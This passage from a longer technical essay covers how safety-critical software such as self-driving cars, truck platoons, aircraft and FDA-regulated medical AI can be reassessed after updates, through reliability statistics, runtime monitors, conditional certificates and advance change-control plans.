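All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a manufacturer cannot simply add a new version's hours to the old one's, because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. They would rely on a long failure-free run of the repaired version to show that the repair was harmless. By that standard, the manufacturer would have to start counting hours again after every update.

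Zhao and colleagues looked for a compromise in which the assessor assigns probability φ to the new version being no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim about human drivers. The table shows how many further miles the new version must drive to support the same claim with 95% confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further miles without a death |
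|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred takes 19 million miles to overcome because the worst prior assigns it all to the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. The old version's miles are no evidence against this possibility, so only the new version's miles can rule it out. A much longer record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one, because it makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe and therefore that the new one is worse. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

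At 80%, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles that the old one needed starting from zero. This seemingly absurd result arises because the two versions start with different support. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a very demanding target, but has only a comparison to support the new one. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version's design should use it.

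Whether 99% is a reasonable value for φ depends on the system and the change. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. For such a system φ would be about 50%, and by the same formula the new version would need roughly 300 million miles, more than in the classical calculation. A well-tested change confined to one partition might justify a much higher value.

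For the thrust reverser filter, "no worse" has to cover both the risk of the reverser opening in flight and the risk from the delay after landing. An engineer can be nearly certain that the filter reduces the first risk and still be wrong about the overall risk. To justify a high φ, somebody has to trace both effects, which is the change impact analysis that the applicant had to do anyway. Operational evidence can therefore add to that analysis but can't replace it. A manufacturer that skipped the analysis because the old version had a good record would have no basis for φ.

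### Changed conditions and coarse records

Safety rules in several industries already accept some form of the argument that a new system is no worse than an existing one. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), these rules do not specify how much weight the argument should carry, so assessors often either count the old evidence in full or discard it.

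Their August 2026 paper considers a self-driving vehicle whose software stays the same while the season changes. In their example, difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor light in heavy traffic, make up 14% of driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. They therefore assume 90% confidence that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim is that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

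With 200 safe summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, as would adding about 120 safe summer ones. The benefit of winter driving levels off because no amount of it can remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

This saving is useful where tests are expensive, but the numbers come from a constructed example. The change is also easy, because the software stays the same and weather and traffic data suggest the new conditions are milder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

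Old records can also lack the detail that a later assessment needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a program that checks a vehicle's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The program can fail by blocking a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. A coarse log records that the program failed, but not in which of these ways.

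The missing detail makes no difference until the program fails, but after a single failure it can matter enormously. Suppose the assessor can't rule out that a sufficiently reliable program would almost never make one of the two kinds of error. If the failure is of that kind, it is decisive evidence that the program isn't reliable enough, and no number of later successes restores 95% confidence. An assessor with only the coarse log would calculate that a finite number of further successes was enough. If the assessor has grounds to believe that even a good program occasionally makes both kinds of error, confidence can recover, but in one example this takes about 10¹³ further decisions, a thousand times more than the assessor would calculate from the coarse log.

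An assessor who applies a conservative method to incomplete records can still reach an optimistic answer. Manufacturers who hope to reuse their records would have to decide, before the first failure, what to log. Even with detailed logs, assessors would still need a way to handle updates, because Salako and Muhammad's results apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings.

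### Where the prior confidence comes from

The results of these calculations depend heavily on the prior. With θ at 0.9, an assessor needs about 7,500 safe demands to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. Lowering θ to 0.5 raises the number to about 29,400, almost as many as the classical method requires.

A manufacturer might justify θ by its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n+1)/(n+2). A θ of 0.9 therefore requires eight successes in a row, and 0.99 requires 98. The rule assumes that the products are alike, and nobody has a good way to measure how alike they are. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic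 flight controls.

Years of use without a failure do not prove that the earlier products had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat such products as having a failure probability very close to zero, which changes the mathematics only slightly. They also acknowledge that the current product may differ from its predecessors in some way that matters. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives target. This would show what certifiers believe, but they would have had little feedback on whether such beliefs were right.

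Simple software is the most promising case. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a small safety monitor that can override the main system, because engineers can verify the monitor by conventional means.

The calculations also assume that each demand is independent of the last, but a car that has driven safely for a month may have had a month of good weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt independence and found that a long run without failures can then reduce confidence. Past a certain length, easy conditions explain the run better than reliable software does. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile if the assessor's confidence beforehand is too low, because even favourable results will eventually lower it.

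If θ is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, a single dangerous failure reduces θ to zero, and the formulas above no longer support any claim. Manufacturers would therefore have a strong incentive to blame the failure on something other than the software.

### Who bears the early risk

In the table of stages, the worst-case risk is highest at the start, when there is no record of safe operation. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers bear much of that risk, while the manufacturer gains from expanding quickly. Unlike passengers, who can decline to board, pedestrians have no say in whether a test vehicle uses the street.

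Keeping the first stage small limits how many people are exposed, but it does not make each trip safer. Strigini and Povyakalo use an example to show why a high θ alone would not be acceptable. If there were a 90% chance that an aircraft's software had no catastrophic fault, but a fault would make it fail on 1% of flights, few people would board. Separate evidence must show that even faulty software would fail rarely, and before the first stage that evidence can only come from testing and analysis. When the old record doesn't carry over to an update, the new release begins with another early stage and faces the same problem.

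Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that manufacturers will have to release self-driving cars before anyone can be confident that they are safer than human drivers. They also think repeating a full road-testing campaign for every software update would probably be unaffordable. They would let a manufacturer deploy if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety and the manufacturer meets strict conditions for reducing the uncertainty after release.

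Their scheme has four parts: as much testing and analysis as practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from use, and a strong safety culture. They explain the need for feedback with a hypothetical campaign that collects 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being missing from the data. If there are ten kinds of such event, three or four will probably be missing, and the missing ones will together occur about once every 27 million miles. If the car can't handle these events and each is fatal, it will be more dangerous than a human driver even though it passed every test.

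Koopman and Wagner propose that manufacturers look for such problems before anyone dies, by tracking safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case, and by investigating near misses as well as crashes. If near misses are 100 times as common as crashes, a fault that would cause a crash every 100 million miles should produce a near miss about every million miles, so the manufacturer can correct it early. Unlike a count of safe miles, this evidence can show which claim in the safety case is wrong.

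The scheme has no formula for how much uncertainty is acceptable, and Koopman and Wagner report no trial of it. It relies heavily on the manufacturer's willingness to act on bad news, and a safety culture is harder for an assessor to measure than a failure rate. Koopman and Wagner warn against releasing a poor product on the argument that later updates will fix it. The scheme also depends on quick approval of repairs, unless the manufacturer withdraws the vehicles while it waits or the regulator has approved that kind of change in advance.

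## Checking safety conditions while systems run together

A farmer couples a baler from one company to a tractor from another. Under Tractor Implement Management, the baler's computer can steer the tractor and set its speed, so that the tractor follows the row of cut hay and stops when a bale is ready. Each manufacturer has assessed its own machine, but nobody has assessed this pair. Fifty tractor models and 200 implements would make 10,000 pairs, before counting optional sensors and later software versions. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) reports that the products then on sale worked only in particular pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together.

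Nobody can assess such a coalition of systems in advance, so several researchers propose that experts beforehand assess the conditions under which each machine is safe, and that the machines' computers check those conditions during operation.

### Certificates with conditions

Schneider and colleagues call their general proposal a digital dependability identity, a machine-readable model of a system's safety requirements, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. The manufacturer builds it during design, issues it with the product and maintains it throughout the product's life. It resembles a modular safety case, except that a computer can evaluate it.

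Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are a narrower first version. Each certificate lists several guarantees, from best to worst. A guarantee depends on demands that other systems must satisfy and on runtime evidence. This evidence can be any check with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a sensor is working. Simple logic links the demands and evidence to each guarantee. For example, guarantee 1 may hold if demand 1 is satisfied and checks 1 and 2 both pass.

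Before release, a safety expert or authorised body examines the argument behind every guarantee, as for an ordinary certificate. In the field, the computers only check whether each guarantee's conditions hold. They start with devices that depend on no other device, such as a scanner that measures the hay, and pass the results up to the baler, which offers the best guarantee whose conditions are all met.

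One hazard in the farm example is that the tractor starts moving by itself while someone is standing next to it. Near houses, preventing this requires grade d on the agricultural safety standard's scale, while the less demanding grade c is enough elsewhere. A baler coupled to a tractor that guarantees only grade c could therefore run automatically in remote fields, but near houses it would not start from standstill or steer by itself. This requires a reliable way to locate the tractor, which Schneider and colleagues assume exists.

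### Two trucks and a radio link

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply the method to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed. The follower must keep at least the distance

d = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L).

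Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. b_F is the minimum braking the follower can count on, and b_L is the leader's maximum braking. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last gives the leader's.

The follower can offer its best guarantee only if the radio delay stays under 300 milliseconds, the follower can measure its own speed, and the leader guarantees that its reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high. If the leader's wheel-speed sensors fail, the leader can still estimate its speed from the engine to within 4 km/h, and the follower moves to its second guarantee, with a longer gap. If the radio is too slow, the follower offers no guarantee and the trucks have to separate.

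Reich and colleagues assume the worst case for braking, in which the leader can decelerate at 9.81 m/s². The example below uses invented figures and also covers a leader that reports a lower braking limit. Both trucks show a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), a is 1 m/s² and b_F is 6 m/s².

| Situation | Reaction time | Leader's speed error | Leader's hardest braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
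| All reports available | 0.4 s | 2 km/h | 6 m/s² | 14 m |
| Leader's wheel-speed sensors fail | 0.4 s | 4 km/h | 6 m/s² | 16 m |
| Leader reports no braking limit | 0.4 s | 2 km/h | 9.81 m/s² | 33 m |
| Radio too slow, follower uses only its own sensors | 1.0 s | 4 km/h | 9.81 m/s² | 53 m |

A designer who had to fix one distance in advance would choose 53 metres, which saves little fuel. Checking the safety conditions while the vehicles are driving allows a distance of 14 metres when everything works.

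But suppose the radio slows down while the trucks are 14 metres apart. The follower, driving 2 m/s slower than the leader, needs more than ten seconds to open a sufficient gap, and the trucks may collide if the leader brakes hard in that time. The certificate would correctly show that the old guarantee had lapsed, but the designer also has to keep the trucks safe while the gap widens.

The calculation also depends on which conditions are checked. If the follower drives onto a slippery patch that halves its braking to 3 m/s², the gap in the first row should be 68 metres, but the certificate would still allow 14 metres unless the checks include the road surface.

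*Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) solves part of the problem of changing conditions. In its protocol, each vehicle reports its braking limit to the vehicles behind it and can't raise that limit until every coupled follower has confirmed that the change is safe. If a confirmation gets lost, the vehicle keeps its old limit. Mair and Althoff proved that no vehicle brakes harder than its followers assume, even when messages arrive late or out of order. The followers measure distance and speed with their own sensors, so they can detect the leader's braking without radio messages.

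### A simple monitor with a safe fallback

The same protocol uses run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex controller and switches to a safe fallback when necessary. Every tenth of a second, the complex controller outputs an acceleration command. The monitor checks whether the vehicle could follow that command for one step and then still stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible. If the command fails the check, a fail-safe controller substitutes the highest acceleration that passes, so the vehicle brakes no harder than it must. If no acceleration passes, the fail-safe controller brakes fully and warns the vehicle behind.

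In one simulation, two trucks were closing in on another vehicle when it braked as hard as it could. Both trucks kept their safe distances, and nothing collided. Each round of calculation took less than 80 of the 100 milliseconds available. Mair and Althoff did not test the protocol on real vehicles, and its guarantee holds only if sensor errors stay within known bounds. When another car cuts in, the protocol initially assumes that the car won't brake harder than 1 m/s² during the four seconds allowed for restoring the gap. If the car brakes harder, the vehicle behind it may start full braking too late.

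Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a similar system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and climbs, then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. It guards against the pilot becoming disoriented or unconscious rather than against faulty software, but it too must detect danger in time and have a safe manoeuvre ready.

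The monitor, the switch, the fallback, the sensors they rely on and the partitions that protect them all need the assurance level required for the hazard. Reich and colleagues state this rule for their truck monitors, which need the highest automotive grade. The complex controller can have a lower level if none of its dangerous commands can get past the monitor.

This can save a lot of work. Suppose the controller has 100,000 lines of code, and the monitor, switch and fallback have 5,000 between them. At the LynuxWorks estimate of 20 lines a day for Level A, the controller would take 5,000 working days and the smaller programs 250. The real saving would be less than the difference, because the controller still needs some evidence. The approach could save more work when the controller changes, since the Level A evidence for the smaller programs would stay valid as long as the monitor's assumptions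 still held.

The monitor has to be very reliable, though. If the controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, then to meet the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor can miss at most one such command in 100,000. By the classical calculation, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 realistic tests without a miss.

A monitor may be the only way to get software that learns from examples approved. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, point out that such software has no complete specification to check it against, and that engineers lack adequate ways to analyse what it has learned. They suggest relying on a simple last layer of defence for safety, while making the other layers good enough that the last one never has to act.

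The saving disappears if the monitor can detect the danger only through the same complex software. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the monitor took the aircraft's position from that network, it would share the network's errors. To avoid this, the designer would have to provide an independent measurement of position or find high-level evidence for the network itself.

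### Choosing what to monitor

In *Runtime Certification* (2008), Rushby proposes deriving the monitor's checks from the safety case, so that they cover the assumptions and high-level safety claims on which the approval depends. He argues that checking detailed software requirements would achieve little, because certified software nearly always meets them.

He illustrates this with an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers, both with known faults, managed the fuel pumps. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that computer could no longer send commands to the pumps. The backup did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed. Faulty requirements caused the problem, so checking the software against them would not have revealed it. A check that the pumps ran at least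 once an hour could have raised an alarm. The check needs a deadline because a monitor can detect that a pump has not started in time, but not that it will never start.

Some assumptions are much harder to check. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched wildly because its motion-sensing unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The software assumed at most one would be faulty. Checking that assumption directly was not feasible, because a computer can't always tell that a sensor is faulty. Rushby suggests also looking for behaviour that never occurred in testing. Such behaviour may be harmless, so the safest response is sometimes just to record it.

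A fallback can also be more dangerous than the fault. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their displays went blank. The display system was designed to treat a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible, so it reset itself when the aircraft really rolled that fast. Unlike a truck, which can usually brake to a stop, an aircraft has to keep flying, and its safest action depends on what else is happening. Rushby therefore wants engineers to choose fallbacks by analysing the whole system. He presents runtime checks as an addition to conventional certification, not a replacement.

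### Safety cases that change in service

A conditional safety certificate selects from arguments that experts have already approved. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a more flexible approach, in which monitoring that casts doubt on part of a safety case should trigger a change to the argument or the system. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes a method that produces a new version of the case each time a system reconfigures itself. People can inspect these versions later, or approve a major change before it happens.

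Denney and Pai's later work addresses practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards and the risk rises while the safety record stays clean. For example, an operator might let a taxiing aircraft stray further from the centre line before a backup takes over, in order to clear the runway sooner. If nothing goes wrong, the operator may relax another safeguard. Denney and Pai's method measures how often each safeguard fails and recalculates the overall risk, which engineers can compare with an approved limit such as one runway excursion per million taxi operations. The published numbers are illustrative, and the software support is preliminary.

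Researchers are still working on the calculations. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to revise confidence in individual claims as operating data arrive. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications as scarce.

### What authorities have accepted

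The US Navy looked for a similar solution years before Sommerville and colleagues wrote. It funded a study of warships whose computers redistribute their work after battle damage. Wells (2004), in *A Systematic Approach towards Conformance Certification in Dynamic Systems*, describes the aim as an "incremental and evolutionary process of certification". Wells worked for The Open Group, an industry consortium that certifies UNIX products.

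A ship may have hundreds of computers, and nobody can test every arrangement of them that might survive an attack. Routine repairs can also cause problems. In one of Wells's scenarios, a ship's new processors are faster on standard benchmarks but run its air-defence program more slowly, and even a complete traditional re-certification would not reveal the slowdown. The team proposed seven layers of certification, from a commercial UNIX platform at the bottom to the whole ship at the top, with higher layers reusing results from lower ones. It also considered run-time checks with a fallback to simpler operation.

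No Navy certification group would work closely with the team. Some had no funding, and others had no clear direction on how to approve future ships. Wells therefore left out a detailed plan for the next phase, and the study reported no measured saving.

Acceptance has gone further where the consequences of failure are limited. The 2017 work on self-adaptive software cites British rules that let drones of up to 20 kg adapt functions such as collision avoidance on their own if they stayed within the operator's sight. The standards body ASTM published F3269, a practice for run-time assurance in drones, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. A manufacturer can use it to structure a proposal, but the aviation authority still decides whether to approve the aircraft.

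There is less guidance for machines that cooperate. Schneider, Reich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety standards gave too little, because they were written mostly for closed systems with little automation. *Overture*, the introduction to a handbook by Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute that developed conditional certificates, acknowledges that the approach has mainly been available through scientific publications.

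### Who answers for the combination

A coalition has no applicant of its own, a problem that conditional certificates partly solve. Each manufacturer applies for approval of its own product, and one product is made responsible for the whole coalition. In the farm example, the baler is responsible because its software controls the tractor. For the trucks, Reich and colleagues choose the follower, since only its software can make the pair safe if the radio fails. The follower's manufacturer might then be held responsible for a crash that began with a false report from the leader, so it would want a say in who may issue certificates and how the leader proves that its report is genuine.

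This works when manufacturers want their products to work together and can agree on common definitions of guarantees and demands. The rival trading firms in the crash of May 2010 had no reason to take responsibility for the market, but the futures exchange controlled the channel through which they all traded. Its automatic check halted trading in the main contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The check needed no information about the firms' programs, but it could act only on that exchange and only after prices had fallen sharply.

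## Approving future changes in advance

A conditional safety certificate lets a machine switch between guarantees that experts have already examined. A regulator can similarly approve software changes in advance. When a manufacturer first applies for approval, it lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the test must show. If the regulator agrees, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new approval.

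The manufacturer still has to produce evidence for every change, but does not have to submit each one and wait for an answer. In the batching model, this cuts the fixed cost F almost to zero for the listed changes, so the manufacturer has little reason to save them up.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has developed this idea in detail for medical software that learns from examples. Such software can improve whenever its maker collects more data, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan to address this problem.

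### The parts of a plan

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August and recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which explains them at length.

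The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each one, the manufacturer states whether a person or the software itself will make it, whether every device will get the same version, and how often updates will come. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

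The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers collecting new data, retraining, testing against pass marks, and releasing the update to users. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a change fails its test and the plan is at fault, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

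The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together, and the FDA won't review them again before release.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The manufacturer then finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it starts. It can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

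A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and releasing the change without one can make the device illegal to sell.

### Retraining a diagnostic model

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company sells software that detects a lung disease in X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on new X-rays if the new model finds the disease in at least 440 of 500 patients in a fixed test set, a sensitivity of 88%. (A real plan would also limit false alarms.) The original model found 450, or 90%. The company can send a retrained model that finds 455 straight to hospitals, but not one that finds 435.

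Suppose the test set contains 400 patients with advanced disease and 100 with early disease, and the original model finds 95% of the first group and 70% of the second. Hospitals then start screening people who feel well, so half of the patients with the disease now have it at an early stage. The model's sensitivity in use falls to 82.5%, below the plan's limit, but the test alone won't reveal this because the model still finds 450 of the 500 patients in the test set.

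The fixed test can also block an improvement. A retrained model that finds 88% of advanced cases and 85% of early ones would detect 86.5% of the hospitals' current patients, four percentage points more than the original. But it would find only 437 patients in the test set, so it would fail.

If the company replaced the test set with one that matches its current patients, the original model would fail too. A better plan would set separate limits for early and advanced disease, or require each new model to do at least as well as the old one on the same recent cases. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep their data relevant as patients, equipment and medical practice change, and how they will monitor performance after release. Monitoring takes time because someone has to establish which patients really had the disease.

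Reusing a test set causes a different problem. Suppose a retrained model really detects 86% of patients like those in the test set, which is below the limit. It has about an 11% chance of passing by luck, by detecting at least 440 of the 500 in the test set. If the company tries ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 70%. Similar models tend to miss the same patients, so the real chance would be lower, but the company would still be choosing models partly because they were lucky.

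Developers can also learn from the test scores without seeing the X-rays. If every version with sharper image processing scores higher, they will keep sharpening, even if this helps only with the scanners in the test set. The FDA therefore asks what measures will prevent this kind of learning when a manufacturer reuses its test data. A company could limit the number of attempts, keep some cases in reserve, or collect new ones for each release. Collecting new cases costs more, which reduces the saving.

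### One plan and its first use

In November 2025 the FDA (2025) authorised a plan for future changes to Fibresolve, software from Imvaria that examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The software gives specialists additional information before they decide on invasive tests. The plan allows a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. Each new version has to meet the statistical standards of the original approval and perform about as well as the version before it.

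*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 2 adds a second model of a different type, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
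|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it did not flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The differences were not statistically significant, but the plan only required evidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure. For software that detects 41% of patients, a ten-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of those it used to find. If a company compared each version only with the one before, several small losses could add up. The comparison with the original device guards against this, as do Fibresolve's fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag.

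Imvaria had used the same 300 patients for the first approval, and their scans dated from 2005 to 2018. In its review of version 1, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA had warned that results on these scans might not hold for modern equipment and that doctors' ways of diagnosing the disease had changed. It required a study with modern scans after the device went on sale. The test of version 2 shows that the update did not seriously worsen the device's results on the old scans, but it does not resolve the FDA's doubt about new ones. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation.

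They also argue that such plans shorten a process that could take years, though they give no measured saving. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. They date the plan to the device's first authorisation, but the FDA's database shows that the agency received the plan on 30 June 2025 and decided on 7 November, 130 days later. If a submission for version 2 alone would have taken about as long, the plan saved no review time on its first use, and the saving would begin with the second update.

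### How many devices have one

Few AI-enabled devices have a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 devices with AI features that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers searched the FDA's records for four elements of each plan: a list of changes, a test protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for only 72% of the plans.

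Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. The makers of some of the other 751 devices may not intend to retrain their models, or may expect too few updates to repay the cost of a plan. Most of the period came before the FDA finished its first guidance. The count includes authorised plans but not the updates that manufacturers made under them, so it doesn't measure how many submissions the plans have replaced.

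### How regulators handle car updates

Car makers send out far more updates than most device makers, and regulators treat them differently. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the approval authority audits the company's general process for managing updates. This software update management system includes procedures for testing updates, recording them and working out what they affect. According to SecureWorld, a certificate for the system lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time.

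The company then decides which of its updates need the authority to extend the type approval, which is the authority's acceptance of that model of vehicle. An update needs an extension if it makes entries in the original approval documents wrong, takes the vehicle outside the earlier test results, or changes a function in a way that affects the type approval. The company can release any other update itself and record its purpose, the affected systems and the tests.

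For example, a company could release new colours for the map display without new approval. An update that changed how hard the brakes respond would need an extension of the approval if the old brake tests no longer covered the car. Each regulated system can carry an identification number for its approved software. Itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the company must be able to show at any time which software versions each number covers.

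The FDA's plans let a manufacturer make significant changes without returning to the regulator, whereas under Regulation 156 any update that affects the approval goes back to the authority, however well the company has tested it. The regulation works more like the division of aircraft changes into minor and major, with an audit of the people who classify them. It is weakest when the company misjudges an update's effects. The authority may find the mistake in the records, but possibly not until the update has reached every car.

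The European Union has made the regulation part of its vehicle approval. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, gives the dates for mass-produced vehicles. The rules have applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send out updates affecting approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to new types generally. Since 7 July 2026 they have applied to every new complete vehicle that gets such updates, including older types still in production. Vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a van with a body built on another maker's chassis, follow on 7 July 2029.

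### The exception in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, its form of certification, after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

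This is close to an FDA plan but much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes. A provider might write that sensitivity on a named test set will stay above 88%, or only that retraining will maintain performance, which would permit almost anything. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two rules.

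Providers now have more time to work this out. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the obligations for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, the exception therefore has almost no record of use.

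It will not apply directly to aircraft or cars. The Act leaves both to their own safety laws, and when the EU writes new rules under those laws, it must consider the Act's technical requirements but not its rule on modifications.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities have been more cautious, partly because DO-178C fits learned software badly. A neural network's behaviour depends on weights set by training, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. The program that runs the network contains few decisions, so a handful of tests can satisfy MC/DC while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

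In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA planned a second proposal to fit the specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's 2024 guidance paper assumes that engineers finish training a model before approval and then freeze it, and excludes learning during operation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise starts with "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, rather than "learning" AI, which changes as it operates.

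Neither authority's document offers a way to certify a model that keeps learning in flight. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but recommends limiting how far the software can change itself. Aviation's caution makes sense given the failure rates involved. If an aircraft's software changed during every flight, no version would build up a record of safe operation, and nobody would have tested the version in use.

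Retraining a frozen model on the ground is an ordinary design change, which the applicant must classify as minor or major. British guidance lets an applicant treat a change as minor if it only varies a parameter within set bounds. A network's weights are parameters too, but there may be millions of them, so engineers can't test every combination within the bounds. An FDA-style plan would avoid that need by testing the retrained network's results. But a test set of a few hundred or even a million cases can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

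### Changes that nobody listed

A manufacturer can list only the changes it foresees, so an FDA plan does not give blanket permission to add new uses or replace the model without restriction, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

Fibresolve complicates this view, since Imvaria's large internal redesign of the software, which added a second model and three new inputs, stayed within its plan. The plan could cover the redesign because version 2 answers the same question about the same kind of patient, so the old test still measures what matters. Whether a plan can cover a change seems to depend less on the change's size than on whether a test chosen in advance can detect the harm it might do.

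The thrust reverser filter shows what advance approval can and cannot cover for conventional software. At the first approval, the manufacturer could have asked for permission to set the filter anywhere from a tenth to three tenths of a second. It would have had to show that the shortest setting still blocked false wheel signals and that the aircraft could stop in time with the longest. Any later adjustment within that range would then have needed no new approval. But the manufacturer discovered the false signals only in service, so it had no reason to include a filter at the first approval. If it later replaced the wheel sensors with sensors that detected the ground differently, these could fail in ways that the old tests never covered.

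Security patches are even harder to plan for. A manufacturer knows it will need them but not which part of the program they will alter. It could list "repairs to security weaknesses" as a permitted change and promise to rerun all its tests, but those would show only whether the patched program still did its normal work, not whether the patch had fixed the weakness or introduced another.

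## What is missed when only the difference is examined

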